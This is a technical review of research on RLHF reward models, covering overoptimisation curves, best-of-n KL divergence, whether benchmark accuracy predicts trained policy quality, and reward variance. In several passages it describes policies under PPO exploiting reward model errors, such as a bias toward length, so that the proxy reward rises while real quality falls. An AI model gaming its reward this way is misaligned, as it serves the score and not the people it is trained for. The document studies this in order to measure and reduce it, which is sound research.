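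None of these measures is practical to apply to thousands of responses at every stage of training, so in 2022 Gao and colleagues used a gold model, a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. They used 90,000 of these pairs to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for validation. Then they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, and plotted the gold model's score against the policy's distance from its starting point.

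The curves rose, flattened and fell. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the measure of distance, and the starting policy's gold reward set to zero, two simple formulas fitted them well:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\log d)$$

The first is for best-of-n and the second for reinforcement learning with PPO. In each, $\alpha$ describes the early gains and $\beta$ how quickly overoptimisation cancels them. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty.) Setting the derivative to zero puts the best-of-n peak at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gold reward is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. The reinforcement learning peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gold reward is $\beta d$.

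With made-up values of $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at $d = 2$, a KL divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to choosing from about 148 responses. Sampling more would make the answers worse, and at $d = 4$ the entire gain would be gone.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it still held when they tested it up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. As the proxies got larger, $\beta$ fell smoothly, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Quadrupling the data improved the gold reward substantially, but going over the same data four times made no difference. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, gained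 less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

These results explain part of why a policy can get worse while its reward rises. Suppose the proxy reward were simply the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Then a response's expected gold reward would rise with its proxy reward, at a rate of

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

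If the noise and the gold reward had equal variances, half of any gain in the proxy reward would be real. Such noise makes optimisation less effective but can never make the gold reward fall. The gold reward did fall, so there must have been another cause, and Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. They also found weak evidence that proxies with the same loss on held-out pairs are equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size, which is mildly encouraging for the direct test. However, all of their proxies learned from the same gold model in the same way, so the finding may not apply to a developer choosing among unrelated reward models.

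Coste and colleagues later made the setup more realistic. They rebuilt it with open models, including a gold model with 7 billion parameters, and flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They also trained reward models in groups of five and combined their scores cautiously, either by taking the lowest score or by subtracting a penalty when the five disagreed. Both methods eliminated overoptimisation under best-of-n. Under PPO they reduced it, and a small KL penalty of 0.01 removed the rest with no notable loss in performance. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimisation required a KL penalty of 0.2, which made the final policy significantly worse.

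Gao and colleagues had found that a KL penalty acted like stopping training early. The penalised policy stayed closer to the initial policy, but its gold reward was no better than an unpenalised policy's at the same distance. They warned that this might depend on their settings. The later results suggest that a penalty is more useful alongside a better reward model than as a substitute for one.

Gold-reward curves can mislead if the gold model shares the proxy's faults, because the curve will then keep rising even as people like the answers less. Gao and colleagues cite correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not carry over to human preferences.

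### Best-of-n as a cheap substitute

Best-of-n shows some of what optimisation does to a reward model, without any training. Its KL divergence depends only on $n$, because only the ranking of the responses matters. Give each possible response a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the starting policy's responses that score below it. For a response of rank $u$ to win, the other $n-1$ must all rank lower, which has probability $u^{n-1}$. Any of the $n$ could be the winner, so best-of-n multiplies the response's original probability by $nu^{n-1}$. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the winning responses gives

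$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n = 16$, this is $2.773 - 0.938 = 1.835$ nats. The top-ranked response becomes 16 times as likely as before, while a response in the middle of the ranking becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

The formula doesn't include the reward model. As long as there are no ties, selecting the highest-scoring of 16 responses therefore produces the same KL divergence from the starting policy whichever reward model scores them. The developer also has no learning rates to tune or checkpoints to choose. The developer samples 16 responses to each of 500 prompts, has a judge grade all 8,000 once, and can then test any number of reward models on them.

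The same samples also give the results for every smaller $n$. Suppose there are $N$ responses to a prompt, sorted from the lowest proxy reward to the highest, and $g_i$ is the gold reward of the $i$-th. The average result of choosing from $n$ of them is

$$\sum_{i=n}^{N}\frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\,g_i$$

because the fraction is the chance that response $i$ has the highest proxy reward in a random group of $n$. Gao and colleagues used an estimator of this kind to draw their curves without fresh samples for each $n$.

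The computing needed for best-of-n rises quickly with the amount of optimisation, because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$. Reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 responses to every prompt. Coste and colleagues stopped at 12,500, or 8.4 nats, and generating and scoring that many responses to 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Their PPO runs mostly stayed below 150 nats, but best-of-n cannot cover that range.

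A nat of KL divergence under PPO is not equivalent to a nat under best-of-n, though. Gao and colleagues found that PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to overoptimise it. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although PPO eventually reached a higher gold reward. Best-of-n is also more limited than PPO because it can make a response at most $n$ times as likely. If the starting policy would write a response once in a billion attempts, choosing the best of 16 will almost never produce it, while PPO can gradually make it the policy's normal answer.

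In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (May 2026), Fang, Han and colleagues found reward models that gave similar results under best-of-n but different results under PPO. All were based on a 3-billion-parameter language model and trained on about 8,000 comparisons, each voted on by several annotators. One was a Bradley-Terry model trained on the share of votes each response received. Another was a Bradley-Terry model trained only on which response the majority chose. A third, the Gaussian model, predicted both an average reward and a variance to represent disagreement. The policy had 1 billion parameters. For both best-of-n and PPO, a 13-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward on the same 500 held-out prompts.

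All three reward models did about equally well under best-of-n. Under PPO, the policies trained with the majority-vote and Gaussian models soon started to get worse, which Fang and colleagues attribute to the policies exploiting errors in the reward. This decline did not occur in the policy trained on vote shares or in policies trained with a fourth kind of reward model, a Gaussian one that also learned whether each response passed a low and a high standard of quality. The experiment used only one small policy and one gold model, so it shows that best-of-n can miss such a difference but doesn't show how often this happens.

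Accuracy would not have been a reliable guide either. Of the first three, the majority-vote model was the most accurate on *RewardBench*, at 75.9 per cent, and the vote-share model the least, at 71.7. On the human votes in PPE, the vote-share model came first, with 59.3 per cent, which fits the PPO results better. But one version of the fourth kind had the best results of all under best-of-n, even though it scored only 56.3 per cent on those votes, lower than the other three.

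## How well accuracy predicts the trained policy

Fang and colleagues compared so few reward models that chance could produce almost any pattern in the results. Other researchers have measured the accuracy of a set of reward models, optimised a policy with each one, and calculated the correlation between the reward models' accuracy and the policies' performance.

Studies usually report a correlation between reward model accuracy and policy quality, which is 1 when more accurate reward models always produce better policies, 0 when there is no relation, and −1 when more accurate ones always produce worse policies. A Pearson correlation measures how close the results lie to a straight line. Spearman and Kendall correlations use only how the reward models rank by accuracy and by the quality of their policies. Kendall's is the share of pairs in which the more accurate reward model produces the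 better policy, minus the share in which it produces the worse one.

### Ten reward models that take turns as gold

Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, Llama-3-Instruct. They used the same set of about 105,000 comparisons for all ten but flipped a different share of the labels for each. They then used each reward model in turn as the gold reward, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations.

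Accuracy here is how often the proxy and the gold model preferred the same response in *RewardBench* pairs. Wen and colleagues also took their 2,733 unique prompts from *RewardBench*. They optimised the policy, again Llama-3-Instruct, either by choosing the best of 1,280 responses or by PPO with no KL penalty.

They call the outcome "policy regret" but measure it with the normalised drop ratio, where higher values are better. The positive correlation they report between accuracy and "regret" therefore means that more accurate reward models tended to produce better policies.

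The Spearman correlation between reward model accuracy and policy performance was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. The Kendall correlations were 0.66 and 0.47, which imply that a developer who picked the more accurate of two reward models would have got the better policy about 83 per cent of the time with best-of-n and 73 per cent with PPO.

Picking the single best reward model was harder. For each gold model, Wen and colleagues found the most accurate proxy, ranked its policy among the others, and took the reciprocal of the rank (1 for first place, 1/2 for second, and so on). The average was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO, compared with 0.31 for a random choice from nine proxies.

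They then varied the test set to see what would make accuracy a better predictor. The results only weakly supported testing on the policy's own responses, although the theoretical case for it had seemed strong. When Llama-3-Instruct wrote the test responses, the Spearman correlation for PPO was 0.65, compared with 0.61 for the original *RewardBench* responses. For best-of-n, it fell from 0.75 to 0.64.

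The quality of the responses in each pair mattered more than which model wrote them. For best-of-n, accuracy predicted the outcome best when the preferred response came from the middle of the gold model's ranking and the other from lower down. For PPO, it predicted best when the preferred response ranked high and the other ranked in the middle. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO pushes the policy further up the gold model's ranking, so agreement about the best responses matters more.

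How well accuracy predicted the outcome also depended on the prompts used to measure it. Under best-of-n, accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with the outcome on mathematics, much higher than for any other category of prompt. Under PPO that correlation was only 0.15, and accuracy on safety prompts predicted the mathematics outcome better, at 0.31. One possible reason is that best-of-n handles each prompt separately, whereas PPO trains one policy on all of them, so a reward model's mistakes on one kind of prompt can affect the policy's answers to another.

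Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation for accuracy slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 under best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 under PPO. But ranking five responses takes more labelling. When Wen and colleagues fixed the number of comparisons an annotator would have to make, the extra responses still helped somewhat under best-of-n but gave no significant advantage under PPO.

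The PPO results are less certain than they look. In a separate experiment on KL penalties, Wen and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.48 with no penalty, and they don't explain why the same reward models gave 0.61 in the main experiment. A penalty of 0.05 raised the correlation to 0.67, but the most accurate reward model became less likely to produce the best policy.

The setup also favours accuracy as a predictor, because the gold model that labelled the test pairs also judged the policies. For developers, the people or programs that label a benchmark are usually different from the people who will use the policy. Wen and colleagues also tried a more realistic version, in which existing open reward models each chose the best of 32 responses and GPT-4o graded the results. More accurate reward models tended to do better, but those with similar accuracy still got noticeably different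 grades.

### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick and colleagues used human preferences as the gold standard. They chose nine popular reward models that did well on *RewardBench* and used each to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using DPO on 8,000 prompts. For six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the resulting policies without knowing which was which. The 12,190 votes also covered three unmodified Llama models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

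The table combines the Arena Scores with the accuracy figures that LMArena published for votes on hard prompts.

| Reward model | Accuracy on hard prompts (%) | Arena Score of its policy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6 | 1216 (1206–1226) |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6 | 1209 (1199–1219) |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1 | 1204 (1194–1212) |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1 | 1200 (1191–1209) |
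| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6 | 1189 (1181–1198) |
| None (starting policy) | – | 1178 (1168–1187) |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4 | 1176 (1166–1185) |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6 | 1173 (1163–1182) |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0 | 1173 (1163–1182) |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3 | 1172 (1163–1180) |

Four of the nine policies scored below the model they started from. Their intervals overlap with that model's, so the votes don't show that training made them worse, but there is no sign that it made them better. The best and worst policies are only 44 points apart. Arena Scores follow the scale of chess ratings, so the best would win about 56 per cent of votes against the worst.

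Accuracy on human votes predicted the Arena Score better than any other measure that Frick and colleagues tried. They reported an overall Pearson correlation of 0.77. Accuracy on answers that a program can check was a weaker predictor, and mathematics was the most useful subject for this kind of check.

A reward model's ability to rank other language models barely predicted the quality of the policy it trained. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B put 20 models in nearly the same order as human voters did on hard prompts, with a Spearman correlation of 0.95. Yet it had the lowest accuracy of the nine reward models on individual pairs, and the policy trained with it was no better than the starting one. Errors on single responses can cancel out when averaged over thousands of votes, but training uses the score of each response.

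Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's scores in its weak categories predicted the trained policy's performance better than its average score did. They standardised the accuracy scores in categories such as coding, mathematics and easy prompts, then summarised each reward model by its lower, middle or upper scores. The correlation peaked at 0.80 when they used scores near the bottom. Their explanation is that the policy can exploit a weakness in any one area. This is plausible, but a rise of a few hundredths in the correlation among nine reward models is little evidence for it.

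To see how little nine reward models can establish, take the correlation of 0.77 and apply the usual method for a confidence interval, which converts the correlation $r$ into a quantity with a roughly normal distribution:

$$z = \frac{1}{2}\log\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(z) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

Here $z$ is 1.02 and its standard error is $1/\sqrt{6}$, or 0.41. The 95 per cent interval for $z$ is therefore 0.22 to 1.82. Converting back gives a correlation between 0.22 and 0.95, so accuracy could be anything from a poor predictor to an excellent one.

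Even this interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the nine reward models as unrelated, although three developers supplied two each. The two Athene models affect the correlation most, since they have the highest accuracy and the best policies. The correlation calculated from the table is 0.71, but without the Athene pair it falls to 0.28, with an interval from −0.60 to 0.85. Some of the people who built the Athene models also worked on the benchmark. The votes are still genuine, but it would be useful to repeat the result with reward models from elsewhere.

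The accuracy test and the final vote also both relied on Chatbot Arena users, and 7,000 of the 8,000 training prompts came from the same pool of conversations as the test pairs. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena Scores for style, their correlation with accuracy on votes fell slightly, while their correlation with accuracy on checkable answers stayed the same. So a small part of the correlation with accuracy on votes may come from voters in both preferring the same formatting and length.

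### Strong under best-of-n, flat under PPO

Malik and colleagues used far more reward models, 113 in all, many of which they had trained themselves. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model trained only to imitate example answers, generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. Each reward model selected one response per prompt. The average test score of the selected responses had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the reward model's score on *RewardBench 2*.

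With 113 reward models, the confidence interval runs from 0.82 to 0.91, though again many of the models are closely related. Accuracy at spotting factual errors was the best single predictor. Accuracy on mathematics predicted results on mathematics and coding tests particularly well.

Malik and colleagues deliberately chose a weak policy for this experiment. When they tried stronger ones, most of the 16 responses were correct, so the reward model's choice among them mattered less. The correlation of 0.87 therefore applies to a policy with plenty of room for improvement, and a developer with a better policy may find accuracy less useful.

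They then used PPO to train the same starting policy with each of 17 reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training. The table shows the range of results for each group of reward models. The best-of-16 scores come from a different set of tests, so they can be compared with each other but not with the PPO scores.

| Group of reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Policy after PPO | Best-of-16 |
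|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu models, trained on matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| Tulu models, trained on flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |
| Tulu models, trained on other prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| Llama Instruct models | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |

Among the nine reward models in the first row, accuracy made almost no difference to the trained policy. The reward model that scored 49.8 produced a policy that scored 60.2, and the one that scored 68.7 produced a policy that scored 59.8. The best policy, at 60.7, came from a reward model that scored 55.6. Accuracy did matter below this range, and the reward model that scored 6.1 ruined its policy.

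Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint for each reward model across a range of training settings, which may have made the plateau look flatter than it was. A reward model that was hard to train with could still get a good result. But the nine policies differ so little that using a fixed checkpoint would have had to change the results a great deal to remove the plateau.

A single correlation between accuracy and policy quality would hide all this. It is 0.72 across all 17 reward models. Without the three trained on flipped labels, it is −0.72, because the Llama models in the last row had the highest accuracy but some of the worst policies.

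### When the reward model and policy have different ancestors

Those Llama models scored highest on *RewardBench 2* and were the best at choosing from 16 responses, yet PPO with them barely improved the policy. The most accurate of the three raised the policy's score from 54.1 to 54.5.

Malik and colleagues attribute this to the reward models' starting points. The nine successful reward models began as versions of Tulu 3, as the policy did, whereas these three began as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The difference is not very large, since Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a pretrained model and differ only in later training. The gap in results remained when they repeated the runs with a smaller KL penalty.

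A mismatch in prompts had a similar but weaker effect. Two reward models were initialized from Tulu but trained only on Skywork's preference data, while PPO used prompts from Tulu's preference data. The policies trained with these reward models scored 57.0 and 58.5, lower than all nine in the first group.

It isn't clear why lineage matters so much. In another experiment, Malik and colleagues had reward models score responses to 977 prompts by eight language models, and found that they slightly favoured responses from the model they were built on or its relatives. A Llama-based reward model might therefore reward the policy for sounding like Llama, which would not raise its test scores, but nobody has checked whether this happened.

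The evidence for the effect also comes from only three reward models, all from one family, and a single policy. Frick and colleagues' results don't show the same pattern. InternLM2-7B-Reward, from an unrelated family, produced their third-best policy, while Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which shares the policy's ancestry, produced no improvement. But they used DPO, so the effect may depend on PPO's repeated scoring.

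Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training recipe of a reward model that does well on the benchmark and apply it to their own base model, instead of downloading the finished reward model. The advice is cautious and fairly easy to follow, but the resulting reward model will not be on the leaderboard, so developers will have to test it themselves.

### The accuracy paradox

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024), Chen, Zhu and colleagues had earlier reached the stronger conclusion that the best policies came from moderately accurate reward models rather than the most accurate ones. They used T5, a family of small language models from 2020, on a dataset of ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models scored the relevance, factuality and completeness of the answers. To get a range of accuracies, they saved each reward model at many points during its training. The relevance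 model's accuracy, for example, ranged from 49 to 69 per cent.

Chen and colleagues trained the policies by PPO, stopped a run if the KL divergence passed a threshold, and judged the results with three other reward models. For each of the three qualities and each size of T5, the best policy came from a reward model in the middle of the accuracy range. They suspect that training with the most accurate reward models leads to overfitting, but leave testing this to future work.

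The judges are the weakest part of this experiment. Their accuracy was 70 per cent for relevance, 78 per cent for factuality and 71 per cent for completeness, barely higher than that of the most accurate reward models tested. When a policy trained with one of those reward models got a low score, the score may have resulted from a judging error.

Looking only at which reward model trained the best policy can also produce a paradox by chance. If accuracy had no effect on the policy and someone trained policies with ten reward models, the best policy would come from a model other than the most accurate one nine times in ten. Chen and colleagues present their results as three-dimensional surfaces without correlations, so it is hard to tell how far ahead the moderately accurate models really were. Their experiment does suggest that the last few points of accuracy may improve the policy little,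 which fits the plateau that Malik and colleagues later found with larger models.

### Six reward models and personal preferences

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures a kind of accuracy that the other studies don't. Each test pair contains two good answers to a question, only one of which meets the needs of the particular person who asked. The reward model is given no information about that person, so it has to choose based on the question and answers alone. The best model tested, Gemini-3-Flash, was right on about 75 per cent of the 2,830 pairs.

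Ma and colleagues tested whether this accuracy predicts policy performance by optimising a 0.5-billion-parameter policy against six reward models, using best-of-16 and then PPO. A judge model graded the answers against a rubric of what each person wanted. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and these grades was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Accuracy on two older sets of personalised pairs correlated more weakly, between 0.03 and 0.14.

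Correlations of 0.37 and 0.26 across six reward models don't support Ma and colleagues' description of their benchmark as a faithful predictor of how a reward model will steer a policy. If the models were ordered at random, the correlation would reach 0.37 about a quarter of the time and 0.26 about a third of the time.

Most of the disagreement between accuracy and policy performance comes from one reward model, InternLM2-1.8B-Reward. It was the least accurate of the six, at about 54 per cent, but produced the second-best policy under both methods. Without it, the correlations would be 0.70 and 0.90. The results depend too much on this one model to show whether accuracy is a good guide.

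Ma and colleagues also report NDCG, a measure that gives extra weight to the top of a ranking. It was 0.92 for best-of-n and 0.93 for PPO, but with six reward models and their formula, a random order averages 0.70, and any order that puts the best one first scores at least 0.90. Their benchmark put the best one first, which a random order would do one time in six.

They argue that the rankings are statistically sound because they measured each accuracy on roughly a thousand pairs per subject, giving a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. That margin shows how precisely they know the accuracy of these six reward models, but not whether accuracy would predict the policies trained with six others.

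Some of the PPO runs may have failed. The policy trained with Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 0.36 on lifestyle questions and 0.02 on society questions, although the reward model was more accurate on society questions. The starting policy had scored about 0.15 on lifestyle and 0.14 on society. Ma and colleagues used no KL penalty, which makes such a collapse more likely. If some runs did collapse, the low correlation partly reflects unstable training.

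### Why the correlations differ

The range of reward models has a large influence on the correlation. Suppose that accuracy and policy quality follow a straight line with some scatter around it. If a study with a wide range of accuracies finds a correlation of $r$, and a second study uses reward models whose accuracies are only $k$ times as spread out, the second should expect

$$r' = \frac{rk}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2k^2}}$$

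With $r = 0.87$ and $k = 1/3$, the correlation falls to about 0.51, even though accuracy is as useful as before. Developers usually choose among a few good reward models, as in the second study. A correlation from a set that includes deliberately bad reward models will therefore overstate how much accuracy helps developers choose.

A narrow range of scores may also explain why Frick and colleagues found a negative correlation between reward models' scores on *RewardBench* and the Arena Scores of their policies. They had picked reward models with high *RewardBench* scores, so those scores varied little. Similarly, when Wen and colleagues trained reward models on different amounts of the same data, the correlation was much lower than for reward models of different sizes, perhaps because the models trained on the same data were so alike.

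How well accuracy predicts the trained policy also depends on the optimisation method. In the two studies with enough data to compare them, accuracy predicted the results of best-of-n better than those of PPO. PPO can push the policy towards very rare responses that best-of-16 would almost never select, and few of these will be in any test set. The clearest example is the Llama-based reward models, which were the best of the 17 under best-of-16 but among the worst under PPO with the same starting policy.

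The effect of using DPO is harder to judge because only Frick and colleagues used it. They warn that PPO carries more risk of overoptimisation than DPO and might need different qualities in a reward model. They found that a reward model's success in picking from 32 responses added little to accuracy as a predictor, but they expect it could be more useful for methods that optimise harder.

The studies judged their policies by different standards: a gold reward model, human votes, ordinary benchmarks, and a judge model with personal rubrics. Accuracy should predict the outcome best when the test labels and the final judgements come from the same source. Wen and colleagues used the same source by design, and Frick and colleagues nearly did. Malik and colleagues separated the two by using new prompts, which makes their high correlation under best-of-n more convincing than the other studies' results.

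Together, the results support using accuracy to reject bad reward models. They give much less reason to prefer one good reward model over another because its accuracy is a few points higher, especially for PPO.

Firmer conclusions would require more reward models, and the main obstacle is compute. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study would need about 29 unrelated reward models to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Testing an 8-billion-parameter reward model on *RewardBench 2* takes about eight minutes, but each of Malik and colleagues' PPO runs took two days on 16 GPUs. Even with only one random seed per reward model, 29 such runs would take about 22,000 GPU-hours.

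## Why equally accurate reward models train different policies

Two equally accurate reward models can train different policies because accuracy doesn't measure whether a model's errors have anything in common, how far apart its scores are, or why it scored one response above the other. The two models can differ in all of these.

### Random errors and shared errors

The simplest kind of error is random noise. Wen and colleagues start from the same model of gold reward plus independent normal noise, $r = r_G + z$, that helped to explain the gold-reward curves. If the two parts have standard deviations $\sigma_G$ and $\sigma_z$, the correlation between the proxy and the gold reward is

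$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_G}{\sqrt{\sigma_G^2+\sigma_z^2}}$$

They computed the accuracy for each amount of noise numerically, but an exact formula also exists. For two responses drawn at random, let $D_G$ be the difference between their gold rewards and $D$ the difference between their proxy rewards, each scaled to have a variance of 1. These differences also have correlation $\rho$, so $D = \rho D_G + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,W$, where $W$ is an independent normal variable. The reward model ranks the pair correctly when $D$ and $D_G$ have the same sign.

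Now plot $D_G$ against $W$. The point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The lines $D_G = 0$ and $D = 0$ cross at an angle of $\arccos\rho$, and the signs differ only in two opposite wedges between them, which make up $2\arccos\rho$ of the full $2\pi$. Therefore

$$\text{accuracy} = 1-\frac{\arccos\rho}{\pi}, \qquad \rho = \sin\!\big(\pi(\text{accuracy}-\tfrac12)\big)$$

The same $\rho$ is the share of the best-of-n gain that remains when choosing by the proxy instead of the gold reward. Let $m_n$ be the average of the highest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 1.77 for $n = 16$. Choosing by the gold reward gains $m_n\sigma_G$. Choosing by the proxy gives a response whose proxy reward is $m_n\sqrt{\sigma_G^2+\sigma_z^2}$ above average. Its gain in gold reward is $\rho^2$ times that, or $\rho\, m_n\sigma_G$. The share $\rho$ is the same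 for every $n$ and for the best policy at any given KL divergence, so in this model the normalised drop ratio is $\rho$.

| Accuracy | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|
| 60% | 31% |
| 70% | 59% |
| 75% | 71% |
| 80% | 81% |
| 90% | 95% |
| 95% | 99% |

Raising accuracy from 60 to 70 per cent nearly doubles the gain, while raising it from 90 to 95 per cent adds very little. But the formula applies only to random pairs of the policy's own responses. If the noise has the same variance as the gold reward, accuracy is 75 per cent on random pairs, 92 per cent on pairs whose gold rewards are two standard deviations apart, and 64 per cent on pairs half a standard deviation apart. So a score of 90 per cent on a benchmark full of easy pairs doesn't mean the policy will get 95 per cent of the possible gain.

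If all errors were like this, equally accurate reward models would train equally good policies, and more optimisation would never lower the gold reward. Wen and colleagues compared this prediction with their best-of-n results and found outliers. When they used the reward model trained on unflipped labels as the gold standard, the gold reward hardly fell for any proxy as $n$ grew. When they used the model trained with 15 per cent of labels flipped, the gold reward fell noticeably for nearly every proxy, even where accuracy was similar.

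Errors that many responses share, such as a bias toward longer responses, can produce a fall like this. Suppose that quality $q$ and length $\ell$ are independent in the starting policy's responses, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. People want quality and mildly dislike responses of unusual length, so the gold reward is $q - 0.1\ell^2$. One reward model gives each response a score of $q$ plus random noise with variance 1. Another gives it a score of $q + \ell$. Both are about 75 per cent accurate on random pairs of responses from the starting policy.

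Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence, as in Gao and colleagues' curves. At each $d$, the best policy raises the gold reward by $d$ with the noisy reward model and by $d - 0.1d^2$ with the one that rewards length.

| KL divergence (nats) | Gain with random noise | Gain with a liking for length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 25 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.0 |

At 1 nat, which is less than best-of-16 produces, only a careful experiment would distinguish the two policies. At 25 nats, one policy is twice as good as the other. The worse policy's responses are now five standard deviations longer than they were at the start, so a test set drawn from the starting policy would contain almost nothing like them.

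The example probably understates the difference, because it assumes that a policy can exploit random noise as easily as length. To exploit noise, the policy would have to learn which particular responses the reward model overrates. Length is much easier to exploit, because an update that lengthens the answer to one prompt tends to lengthen answers to others too. A bias toward length also pushes the policy consistently toward longer answers, whereas the effects of random errors largely cancel out.

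### Scores that are too close together

A reward model can also put every response in the right order and still be a poor teacher. Razin and colleagues show that the spread of its scores determines how fast the policy can learn. They measure the spread by the reward variance, which for a prompt $x$ and a policy $\pi$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

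Accuracy depends only on the sign of the difference between two scores, and reward variance only on its size. The reason that size matters is in the gradient, the direction in which training moves the policy's parameters. Leaving out the KL penalty, the gradient for one prompt is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[(r(x,y)-\bar r(x))\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

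where $\bar r(x)$ is the policy's average score. If all the likely responses score close to the average, the gradient is close to zero and the policy hardly changes.

A small gradient at the start would do little harm if it grew quickly. Razin and colleagues' first theorem rules this out for an idealised form of training, with exact gradients and infinitely small steps. Let $t_\Delta$ be the time until the policy's average reward has risen by $\Delta$. The reward here can be the gold reward, the proxy or any other, as long as it lies between −1 and 1. Then

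$$t_\Delta \;\ge\; \frac{\min\{1-e^{-\Delta/9},\;1-e^{-7/(3\beta)}\}}{8L^2J^2}\cdot\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim S}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

The variance is measured over the reward model's scores for responses from the starting policy $\pi_0$. $L$ is the maximum length of a response, $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty, and $J$ bounds how strongly the policy's predictions react to a change in its parameters. Dividing the variance by 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times longer. The theorem gives only a minimum, so high variance doesn't guarantee fast learning.

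The next theorem compares two reward models on a simpler policy that has a separate adjustable number for each possible response. Let $y^+$ be a response whose gold reward is more than $\Delta$ above the policy's starting average, and let $|\mathcal{Y}|$ be the number of possible responses. For any starting policy, there are reward models $r$ and $r'$ such that

$$\mathrm{acc}(r)=1 \ \text{ and } t_\Delta \text{ is as large as one likes}, \qquad \mathrm{acc}(r')\le \frac{2}{|\mathcal{Y}|} \ \text{ and }\ t_\Delta = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}\right)$$

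A perfectly accurate reward model can train the policy arbitrarily slowly, while one that ranks nearly every pair wrong can train it quickly. The fast one gives $y^+$ the top score and all other responses low scores in the wrong order. The full theorem covers almost any two levels of accuracy and any choice of test pairs, including the policy's own responses.

The slow reward model in the proof gives tiny scores to everything, but multiplying them by a large number isn't a complete solution, as an example with a fixed range of scores shows. In this example, the starting policy can write only four responses to the earlier question about the president of South Africa, and both reward models use the full range from −1 to 1.

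| Response, from best to worst | Starting probability | Accurate reward model | Inaccurate reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right name, with a source | 0.01% | 1 | 0 |
| Right name | 49.99% | 0.01 | 1 |
| Former president's name | 49.99% | −0.01 | −1 |
| Gibberish | 0.01% | −1 | 0.5 |

The first reward model orders all six pairs correctly, and the second orders only three. But the first has a reward variance of about 0.0003, and the second about 1. With exact gradients and no KL penalty, raising the probability of the plain right name from 50 to 90 per cent takes about 100 times as long with the first as with the second. Measuring accuracy on the policy's own responses wouldn't reveal this difference either, because nearly every pair of different responses would contain the two common ones, which both reward models order correctly. Multiplying the first model's scores by 100 would speed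 up training, but the gibberish would then score −100, and a single sample could outweigh the rest of a training batch.

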